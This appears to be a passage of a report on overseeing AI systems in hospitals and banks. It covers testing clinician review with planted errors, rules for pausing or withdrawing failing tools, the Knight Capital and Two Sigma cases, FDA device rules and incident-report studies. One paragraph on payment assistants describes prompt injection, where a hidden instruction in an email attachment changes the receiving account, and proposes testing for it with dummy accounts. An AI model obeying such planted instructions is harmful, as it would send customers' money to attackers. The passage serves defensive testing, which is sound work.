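When doctors sign every note and change very few, as suppliers often point out, the tool may be excellent or the doctors may be signing without reading. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing clinicians an explanation of its advice did not significantly reduce this effect. In the Kenyan clinics, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes.

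Even careful clinicians see too little to judge a system's overall performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they get alerts one patient at a time, which is partly why hundreds of hospitals could use the first Epic sepsis model without noticing how poorly it performed.

Planted errors measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Someone inserts a known mistake, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, into a draft and records whether the doctor corrects it. If doctors catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, and correct 35 real ones in the same month, there were probably about 50 real errors, 15 of which reached patients' records. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%, so doctors could have missed between 6 and 29 real errors.

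The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and the best way to achieve this is to copy mistakes the tool has made. Every planted error must be removed before the note reaches the patient's record, so it is safer to plant them in copies of old cases mixed in with a doctor's normal work. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and that the results are for judging the process, since doctors who fear punishment may read carefully only when they suspect a test.

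### When the system also acts

A doctor can delete a wrong sentence from a draft before it does harm, but if the system orders the drug or sends the payment itself, the harm may be done before anyone reads the log. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the task. An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

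Actions are sometimes easier to check than text because they leave a trace in other systems. If a customer asks a bank's assistant to freeze a lost card, the bank can check automatically whether the card is frozen, and it can compare every payment with the instruction behind it. But the assistant might have reached the right result in the wrong way, for example by skipping the identity check or opening another customer's account. The bank therefore needs to log every step, including the data the assistant read and the permission it used, and reviewers should read the logs of whole tasks.

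Attackers can also exploit a system that takes actions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that hidden instructions in the material a model reads can substantially change its output. An email attachment might contain an instruction to change the account that receives a payment. The bank can test for this by sending such messages to dummy accounts and counting how many of the instructions the assistant follows.

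Monthly sampling is enough for actions that staff can reverse, such as booking an appointment. A large transfer or a dose of a dangerous drug has to be checked beforehand, and a person often has to approve it. The bank should also test those approvals by planting incorrect requests, because an employee who approves 200 correct transfers a day may well approve an incorrect one.

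## Stopping a failing system and returning it to use

When a monitoring chart raises an alarm, staff have to decide what to do with the system. The alarm may be false, and even if it is real, switching the system off may harm more people than leaving it on.

### From alarm to return

Suppose the example hospital's sepsis alert misses 22 of about 90 sepsis cases in a quarter, which puts it in the yellow zone of the traffic-light rule. An alert that is working properly still leaves the green zone in about 4% of quarters, so staff first have to find out whether its performance has really worsened. A second clinician rereads the 22 records to confirm that the patients had sepsis. Someone else counts the patients who received no score and lists recent changes to the software, the laboratory and the wards.

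Operators can limit harm before they confirm that a system is failing. A hospital that suspects a fault in its alert system can tell nurses on the first day that the absence of an alert is no reason to check a patient less often. This has little downside if the system turns out to be working. A bank whose payment software seems to be malfunctioning should pause it before investigating, because losses may grow by the minute.

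Staff then work out which patients the fault affected, starting from the date it began. Here the alert missed seven patients in the first half of the quarter, about the normal number, and 15 in the second half. The hospital has admitted about 2,250 people since the halfway point. Doctors first check the patients still on the wards, then go through the records of those who have left.

According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests that after an AI "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and have an independent party verify the remedy. A lender that scored applicants on faulty data for three weeks would have to rescore about 7,000 of them. It could not rely on complaints, because applicants rarely know that an error led to their refusal.

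To find the cause, staff can run the hospital's fixed set of test cases through the alert. If the results match last year's, the cause is probably in the incoming data, the patients or the way clinicians record sepsis. In this example, the software is unchanged, but the laboratory has changed the units it uses for lactate, which rises when organs get too little oxygen. The new numbers are one-ninth of the old ones, so very sick patients have been getting low scores.

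The correction is to convert the lactate units. Staff then re-test the repaired alert on the hospital's 200 most recent sepsis cases, and it must catch at least 170 to show that it meets the 80% target. They also run it on recent patients without sepsis, because a repair that restores sensitivity could double the false alarms.

Once the alert passes its tests, the hospital can withdraw its warning to nurses, but it should watch the alert more closely for the next few months because a second fault may have begun at the same time as the first. If it uses the running score described earlier, it can restart the score at 1 and lower the trigger from 20 to 7. The lower trigger detects a new drop in performance sooner but causes more false alarms.

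### Between a warning and a full stop

Most faults call for a milder response than stopping the system completely. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, recommends that banks throttle a system, then constrain it, then put a person in the loop, and only then stop it. The table applies similar steps to the sepsis alert and to a bank assistant that sends payments.

| Step | Sepsis alert | Payment assistant |
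|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Tell nurses not to treat silence as an all-clear | Tell staff to read its requests more closely |
| Slow it down | Of no use, since alarms are urgent | Cap it at 60 payments an hour |
| Narrow its use | Switch it off for dialysis patients only | Block payments to new accounts |
| Add a human check | A nurse examines every patient over 70 each shift | An employee approves every payment |
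| Run it silently | Record the scores but show no alarms | Let it draft payments that staff send themselves |
| Stop it | Bedside checks replace it | Revoke its access to the payment system |

The right step depends on how fast harm builds and how fast people can react. If the assistant sends 600 payments an hour and an employee takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and reach the controls, 200 payments will have gone out by then. A cap of 60 an hour would reduce that to 20. Greenberg Traurig lists rate limits and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a preset limit, among the controls the OCC framework mentions for AI agents. With the sepsis alert, only about one real case arises a day, so the hospital can leave the decision to a person.

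Switching the alert off also removes any benefit it still provides. At 75% sensitivity, it catches 150 of the 200 patients who develop sepsis in 10,000 admissions. Suppose that nurses without an alert would recognise three-quarters of sepsis patients in time, and that nurses with a working alert spot three-quarters of the patients it misses.

| State of the alert | Sepsis patients it misses | Share of these whom nurses spot | Patients whom both miss |
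|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (85% sensitivity) | 30 | Three-quarters | About 8 |
| Degraded (75%) | 50 | Three-quarters | About 13 |
| Laboratory feed broken (20%) | 160 | Half, because nurses trust the silence | 80 |
| Off | 200 | Three-quarters | 50 |

About 13 sepsis patients are missed by both the degraded alert and the nurses, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 10. Switching the alert off would still be a mistake, because the number of missed patients would rise to about 50. Stopping would help only if the fallback caught at least about 94% of sepsis patients. With the broken feed, however, about 30 fewer patients would be missed if the alert were switched off, because nurses would stop relying on it.

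These figures probably overstate how many of the alert's misses nurses would catch, since nurses may well miss the same difficult patients as the model. If nurses spotted only half of the degraded alert's misses, nurses and the alert together would miss 25 patients, still half as many as with the alert off. But the table leaves out the time nurses spend on false alarms, which they could give to other patients if the alert were off.

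A lender that switches off its credit score still has to decide 10,000 applications a month. Reviewing them by hand at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours a month, or more than 30 full-time staff. The lender could instead return to its previous score, or approve only applicants in the four safest bands while it investigates. Approving four bands instead of six would turn away 2,000 more applicants a month, most of whom would have repaid.

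### Deciding in advance who may stop it

Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, asked "Who has the authority?" at a conference in November 2026, and wanted health systems to answer that before they introduce an AI tool. Health Data Management divides this authority into the power to override the system immediately, the power to suspend its use across a unit, and the power to decide that it is safe to bring back.

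Different people should hold these powers. A bedside nurse has to be able to override one alarm without asking anyone, and whoever is in charge of a ward at night has to be able to suspend the alert there. Restoring the alert is less urgent, so the hospital can ask more of the people who approve its return, and the person who repaired it should not be one of them.

Each power needs a named holder and a deputy for nights and weekends. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that accountability spread across a committee tends to stall when speed matters most. A committee can still review the decision the following week. For the sepsis alert, the arrangement might look like this:

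| Trigger | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm looks wrong | Any nurse or doctor | They override it and record the reason |
| More than three patients on a ward go unscored in a shift | Nurse in charge of the ward | The ward switches to bedside checks |
| 20 to 25 missed cases in a quarter | The alert's named owner | The wards get a warning, and a review starts within two days |
| 26 or more missed cases in a quarter | Medical director | The alert runs silently if the fallback would do better |
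| The repaired alert passes its re-test | Medical director and an independent clinician | Wards return to it one at a time |

A trigger for stopping a system must be specific enough for a tired employee to apply. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that, under the OCC framework, a bank may document before deployment when an AI system could require human review or suspension, and may state the system's boundaries in terms the bank can test. A rule to stop an assistant that sends more than five payments in an hour to accounts opened that week is testable, unlike a rule to stop it if it seems unreliable. The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. That would justify suspending an assistant that waives fees without permission, even if each waiver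 is sensible.

The OCC covers the rest of the response under resilience. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system, keep its business running, recover, and remedy the damage, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The arrangements may also cover other companies' AI agents that deal with the bank through its own channels. The OCC was mainly addressing generative and agentic AI, but the plan is sensible for a conventional credit score as well. Greenberg Traurig's advice to plan for incorrect operation as well as outages matters most, because banks have long practised for outages, but a faulty AI system may keep running.

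Some bankers regard stopping a failing model as a weak point. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 American banking professionals in April 2026 and asked which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting failures to regulators, 34% chose "model kill-switch protocols" (the procedures for switching a model off), and the other 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

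Survey respondents had to pick a weakest area, even at well-prepared banks, and were not asked whether their banks could switch models off. Random answers would have put 50% in the top two areas instead of 72%. Wolters Kluwer's (2026) press release blurred this by stating that 34% said the protocols "aren't in place", and American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, went further. The survey supports only the conclusion that bankers feel less ready to stop a model and report its failure than to deal with customers or attackers afterwards.

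### Keeping the fallback and the records usable

A fallback gets worse if nobody uses it. Nurses who have relied on a sepsis alert for five years may be out of practice at spotting sepsis themselves, and new nurses may never have worked without one. A good fallback also doesn't depend on the parts of the system most likely to fail. British hospitals use a score called NEWS2, which adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Nurses can calculate it on paper from bedside measurements, so it still works when the laboratory feed fails.

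Each ward could work one shift a quarter without the alert, while a clinician watches the scores hidden from ward staff and steps in if a patient needs help. The drill would show how long the ward takes to switch over and whether staff can find the forms. It would include too few sepsis cases to measure how often nurses recognise sepsis unaided, so the hospital needs records from before it introduced the alert to measure that.

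A lender's fallback may be the credit score it used previously. To keep that score usable, the lender has to keep paying for its licence and data, and retain someone who understands it. Once a month, the lender can run a day's applications through the old score and check that the results arrive on time and look normal.

Staff also need records that let them reconstruct what happened. Greenberg Traurig's list includes the inputs, the sources and tools the system used, approvals, overrides and changes to the system. For the sepsis alert, the hospital should store each input exactly as it arrived. If it had kept only cleaned lactate values, nobody could have seen that the units had changed. Because a generative system can give different answers to the same input, the bank or hospital also has to save the original answer.

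The National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can revoke an AI agent's access and preserve its prompts and activity logs. Staff should copy the logs before they restart or reinstall anything, since a restart can erase them.

### Knight Capital and Two Sigma

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The program was conventional software that followed fixed rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

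Knight was adding code to its order router so that customers could join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had turned on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop, and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

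From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept trading regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

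Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool did not display the limit, sent no alerts and could not block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there as well. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

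Most of this applies to AI. A supplier updating a sepsis alert could also miss one server, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake. The usual first response to a bad update is to restore the previous version, but that is also a change and can make things worse. Where losses grow by the second, staff should disconnect the system before looking for the fault, and an automatic limit should disconnect it if they are slow.

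Methods for detecting failures are harder to transfer from finance to healthcare. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A bank can check an AI assistant's payments in the same way, but no check that simple can show that a patient's sepsis score is too low.

Knight had also missed a warning the previous October, when staff left test data in a trading system after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticised the firm for preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred. After the lactate fault, the example hospital should therefore check the units of every laboratory result that any of its AI tools reads.

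Staff at Knight did not know what was wrong, but some employees at Two Sigma, an investment firm that uses computer models to choose what to buy and sell, had recognised vulnerabilities in its models by March 2019. The firm did not address them until August 2023. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against Two Sigma for failing to reasonably address the known vulnerabilities. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

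In a later case, the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a former employee of the firm, manipulated its models to collect millions of dollars in undeserved pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025).

Two Sigma already knew about the weakness, so better monitoring would have added little. A firm in that position needs a list of known faults, each with an owner who must, by a set date, fix it, restrict the system or get a senior manager to accept the risk in writing. It also has to control who can change a live model, so that a developer whose bonus depends on the model's results cannot alter it without review. Hospitals face a less visible version of the same problem when a safety case lists poor performance on dialysis patients as a "known limitation" and nobody returns to it.

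### Four ways to correct a model

Some faults, such as inputs in the wrong units, lie outside the model and are simple to fix. If the model no longer fits its patients or borrowers, the organisation can change the model's decision threshold, recalibrate it, retrain it or withdraw it.

Moving the threshold is the quickest fix. Suppose the sepsis alert has fallen to 75% sensitivity, and the scores of patients with and without sepsis each follow a bell curve of the same width. Moving the threshold to restore 85% sensitivity would lower specificity from 90% to about 82%. Over 10,000 admissions, the alert would catch 20 more patients and sound about 770 more false alarms, or 39 for each extra patient. Nurses would get nearly ten alarms a day instead of five or six. If that made them act on 70% of correct alarms instead of 80%, they would act on 119 correct alarms, one fewer than before.

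Changing the alert threshold can also hide a fault. If the hospital had lowered the threshold in response to the lactate problem, very sick patients would still have had the wrong scores, and the alert would have sounded far too often once the laboratory went back to the old units.

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but keeps their ranking. If defaults have doubled in every band of the credit score, the lender can convert each prediction into odds (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) and multiply all the odds by the same factor. In band four, the predicted odds were 0.03/0.97 and the actual odds are 0.06/0.94, so the factor is about 2.06. A predicted risk of 1% becomes about 2%, and 10% becomes about 19%. Working with odds keeps any prediction from exceeding 100%.

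Estimating one factor for all borrowers takes fairly little data. About 360 of the 6,000 loans granted in a month would now default, and chance would rarely change that count by more than a tenth. Band four alone would have about 60 defaults, and chance could change that count by a quarter, so a lender that calculated a separate factor for each band from one month's loans would partly be fitting noise.

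The main danger of recalibration is its timing. The lender learns about defaults a year or two late, so if defaults rose because of a short recession, it may raise its default predictions just as the economy recovers. It would then overcharge borrowers or turn away good ones. Recalibration also does not help if the score no longer separates good payers from bad.

Retraining a model on newer cases can help it pick up new patterns, such as the effect of higher interest rates on people with large debts, but the old system may have influenced the new data. If treatment after an alarm prevents 85 cases of sepsis, the records show 85 patients with worrying signs who never developed it. A model retrained on those records would give lower scores to later patients with the same signs. A hospital can reduce this problem by training on clinicians' judgements of who needed treatment.

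A retrained model is a new version, so it needs new evidence. The example hospital would take 200 days to collect 200 new sepsis cases. Testing on older cases would be faster, but the supplier may have used some of them for training, which would make the results look too good. Staff should also run the old and new versions on the same patients and read the records of those whose sepsis only the old version detected, to check whether the alert has become worse for a particular group.

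Withdrawing a model ends both its errors and its benefits. It is the right choice when nobody can find or fix the fault in reasonable time, or when the fallback performs as well. It is difficult when other systems depend on the model's output or the organisation has nothing to replace it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 21% of bankers named the lack of an exit strategy as the dependency that brings the most systemic risk to their AI operations. Running a withdrawn model for a few months without using its output keeps open the option of returning to it and helps to show whether the fault was in the model.

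### Changing a medical device after clearance

A hospital can sometimes adjust its own threshold in an afternoon, but a device maker may need the FDA's permission to change its product. Under the ordinary rules, a maker must submit a new 510(k) application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Solaiman (2025) explains in *From Bench to Bedside* that device regulation has typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. These rules poorly suit a maker that wants to retrain its model every year, and it may put off a useful correction to avoid the paperwork.

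In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each planned change
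- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The plan for a sepsis alert might allow the supplier to retrain it once a year on recent patients. The protocol could require the new version to reach 80% sensitivity and 88% specificity on 400 sepsis cases from at least five hospitals that supplied no training data, and to do no worse than the old version for patients over 80. If the new version failed, the supplier would keep the old one. The plan could not let the supplier turn the alert into a tool that prescribes antibiotics, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. A supplier that departs from its protocol may need to make a new submission.

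Most authorised AI devices still have no such plan. The FDA had authorised about 1,000 AI devices by the end of 2024, when the final guidance appeared, and few came with one. The number has grown since, but it is uncertain how many devices now have a plan.

The plans are of limited use for correcting failures because they cover only changes that the maker foresaw, and many faults are unexpected. A plan whose protocol sets a low pass mark would also let a worse version through without further FDA review. The plans are best suited to routine updates, such as the yearly retraining.

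### When a supplier changes the model unasked

When another company updates the model underneath a generative device, the device's performance can change without any action by its maker, according to the National Law Review's account of the FDA's discussion paper. A change control plan doesn't solve this by itself, because its protocol requires the maker to test a change before release, and an unannounced update reaches patients before the maker can test it. The maker is still responsible for the device, so it has to find out what changed, retest the product and decide whether the change needs a new submission.

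The National Law Review advises makers to define which changes trigger a reassessment and to sign contracts that require model suppliers to give timely notice of changes. A maker can also pay for access to a fixed version of the model, which prevents unexpected changes for a while. But suppliers retire old versions, so the maker needs enough warning to test the replacement before losing access to the old one.

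A bank's software supplier may use another company's model, and the bank may have no contract with that company. Greenberg Traurig stresses that the bank is still accountable to regulators if the system malfunctions. The bank can ask its supplier to pass on notices of model changes and to name the version in use, but the supplier can share only what it knows.

A daily test gives some protection when a supplier changes a system without notice. Suppose a hospital runs 100 stored consultations through its note-writing tool every night, and normally about four of the notes differ in an important way from the approved version. If the hospital investigates whenever ten or more differ, chance alone will trigger an investigation two or three times a year. If an update raised the usual number to 15, the test would have a 94% chance of triggering an investigation on the first night. The hospital could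 then have doctors write notes themselves, or check each draft against the recording, until the supplier explained what had changed.

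## Reporting incidents and what the reports show

When staff contain a fault, they protect their own patients or customers, but other hospitals and banks may be running the same software. Reporting the incident can warn them. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or could have done so. The law requires firms to report only some incidents.

### Who must report, and how fast

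| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Written for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reports | Manufacturers to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | No |
| US device reports | Hospitals to the manufacturer, and to the FDA for deaths | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days | No |
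| EU device vigilance | Manufacturers to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | No |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or one that disrupts critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms to their supervisor | Major computer incidents | First notice within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report a month after the update | No |
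| US banking rule | Banks to their main federal regulator | Computer incidents that seriously disrupt the bank | 36 hours after the bank decides that the incident qualifies | No |

Reporting rules that were not written for AI cover an AI failure only if it looks like a faulty device or a broken computer system. If a bank's payment assistant went down for three hours and cost the bank €200,000, the bank would probably have to report it under DORA. It probably wouldn't have to report a credit score that slowly lost accuracy, because the computers would be working normally and the data would be intact.

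American hospitals may report malfunctions but do not have to. In the lactate example, the hospital would have to report only if it had reason to suspect that the alert contributed to a death or serious injury. Even then, the duty would apply only if the alert were legally a medical device, and many prediction tools used on wards are features of record software that the FDA has never authorised.

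The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, whether the AI system led to them directly or indirectly. A hospital or lender that notices a serious incident has to tell the supplier first, then the authorities. The supplier must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

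Device makers and many banks have less to report under the AI Act because other rules already cover them. The maker of an AI medical device reports deaths and injuries through device vigilance, and under the Act it reports only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. The same limit applies to the supplier of a credit score if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it. This probably includes a bank that builds its own score and reports under DORA. The bank might have to report a score that unlawfully disadvantaged applicants from one ethnic group, but probably not a doubling of defaults in every score band.

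The European Commission published draft guidelines on these reports in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August. The draft gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on a wrong AI reading of a scan. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start when the postponed high-risk rules take effect, in December 2027 for credit scores and August 2028 for medical devices.

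None of these deadlines limits how long a fault may go unnoticed. The example hospital's running score may take more than two months to show that sensitivity has fallen, and the 15 days would begin only then. An EU rule better suited to gradual decline requires device makers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of minor incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. A maker could report a rise in missed sepsis cases under this rule if hospitals told it about them.

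### What the device reports contain

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 of its reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Manufacturers and others had classed 857 (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Nothing in either death report suggested that the device had caused the death.

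A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor together account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. They also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four most-reported types of device account for only 82%.

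Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier analysis of 266 MAUDE reports, filed between 2015 and October 2021, on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm, 9% described disruption to care, and 4% described near misses. Most of the rest described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances. More than half of the 43 harmful events involved extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan. Only 25 of the 266 reports were mainly about an error by the algorithm.

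Reports of mistakes in how people used a device were more likely to describe harm than reports of faults in the device. Only 18 reports involved mistakes in use, but 10 of them described harm, compared with 33 of the other 248. Five of the 18 came from people whose home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The monitor could detect irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, so it had worked as designed. At least one of these people put off seeking help because of the result.

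Both studies used the same database for overlapping years, so adding their totals would be a mistake. However, they cover largely different devices. In the earlier study, one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly because of mechanical faults. That model can account for at most 101 reports in the later study, because only the top two types of device have more. The earlier researchers left out blood glucose meters because they found no evidence that the meters used machine learning, but DarioHealth's monitor accounts for 29% of the later study's reports. The studies' findings about AI therefore depend heavily on which products the researchers count as AI.

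### What recalls add

A recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that breaks FDA rules. It may involve no more than a software update, so a recalled device often stays in use. Three studies count recalls of AI devices:

| Study | AI devices examined | Authorised up to | Recalls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 devices |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | 162 recall events |
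| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 | 182 recall events, involving 60 devices |

All three relied on FDA records, so most of the devices and many of the recalls must be the same. Ren and colleagues took their devices and recall count from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the figure of 43 in 903 is one finding published twice. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 17 more recalled devices in a set only 47 products larger. The later cut-off allowed time for more recalls, but the teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently.

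*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of recalls among AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Software design caused 68 of the 162 recalls (42%), compared with 7% of recalls among 510(k) devices that do not use AI. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37 recalls. The difference does not show that AI models are especially prone to failure, because AI devices contain more software than devices such as hip implants, and "software design" could mean a faulty model or a badly placed button.

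Chen and colleagues found that only two of the 162 recalls had "use error" as their recorded cause, which comes mainly from the manufacturer. Ren and colleagues used problems described in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found that problems with use were the most common kind among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. The two results are compatible because different records can classify the same event differently. A nurse's misreading of a confusing screen, for example, may be recorded as a use problem in one and a design fault in the other.

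Ren and colleagues found no matching report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a hospital that relied on these databases would have had no warning for about half of them. Devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to have been recalled (27% against 2.7%), but this is weaker evidence of early warning than it looks. Manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may record the same event. The analysis also did not separate reports filed before a recall from those filed after it.

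Lee and colleagues found that about 43% of recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that publicly traded companies accounted for about 92% of the recalls. Larger companies may make worse devices, but they also tend to sell to more hospitals, so their customers have more chances to find a fault.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

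MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so its report counts alone cannot show which device has the higher rate of reports. Suppose one sepsis alert has 60 reports after scoring 3 million patients, and another has six after scoring 100,000. The first has 2 reports per 100,000 patients and the second has 6.

The number of unreported events matters just as much. If hospitals report one in five problems with the widely used alert and one in fifty with the other, each alert has had 300 problems, and the true rates are 10 and 300 per 100,000 patients. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons why people don't report. Staff may not connect the harm with a device, know how to report it, or work where reporting is usual.

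One report can also cover many events. Of the 903 devices Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were of types whose makers are allowed to group certain malfunctions into summaries instead of reporting each one.

The reports also leave out basic details, and those on AI devices leave out more than most. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of reports on AI devices gave no date for the event, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation, compared with 13%. None gave the location, so nobody can tell whether ten reports describe one hospital's broken data feed or a fault at ten hospitals. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that researchers also cannot fully connect software updates with later incidents, and cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates.

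Even a detailed report may be in the wrong category. In 2019 a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst, not the software. WAVE, a remote heart-monitoring platform, had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions that harmed nobody. In both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts, and a similar failure could kill a patient.

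A missed diagnosis is rarely recognizable as a malfunction. The example hospital's alert misses 30 of 200 sepsis patients when it works normally, and 50 if its sensitivity falls to 75%. A doctor who reviews one of those 50 records cannot tell whether the patient is among the 20 extra misses. Babic and colleagues give a similar example. If a device gives one patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient is healthy, nobody can call that an error. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no individual patient's report would reveal this. Doctors may also file no reports about a tool they find useless and ignore.

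### The reports about a surgical navigation system

Incident reports can look much more damning than the evidence behind them. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had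 strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports per year rose roughly ninefold. The AI may have caused some of the rise, but surgeons may also have used the system in many more operations or become more likely to report problems. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The reports do not include the number of operations, so we cannot tell from them whether the number of reports per operation rose.

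According to an Acclarent post that Reuters quotes, the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and find the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports instead allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, so an investigator would have to establish whether the new software could affect the displayed position at all. The best evidence would come from replaying the system's logs from the operation with the AI functions on and then off, and comparing the results with scans that show where the injury occurred.

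The two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The reports do not establish a cause, but Integra understates them, because many allege a particular error that somebody could check. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and a court order restricts access to some of the evidence.

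Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The number of AI failures could be higher or lower, because this count would include a faulty menu but exclude a wrong reading that the reporter blamed on a technician.

Other makers also dispute what reports about their products show. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event and no harm to patients. It attributed some of the incidents to how data were displayed, but declined to explain every case fully. According to another report, Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, mislabelled body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report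 did not indicate any safety issue.

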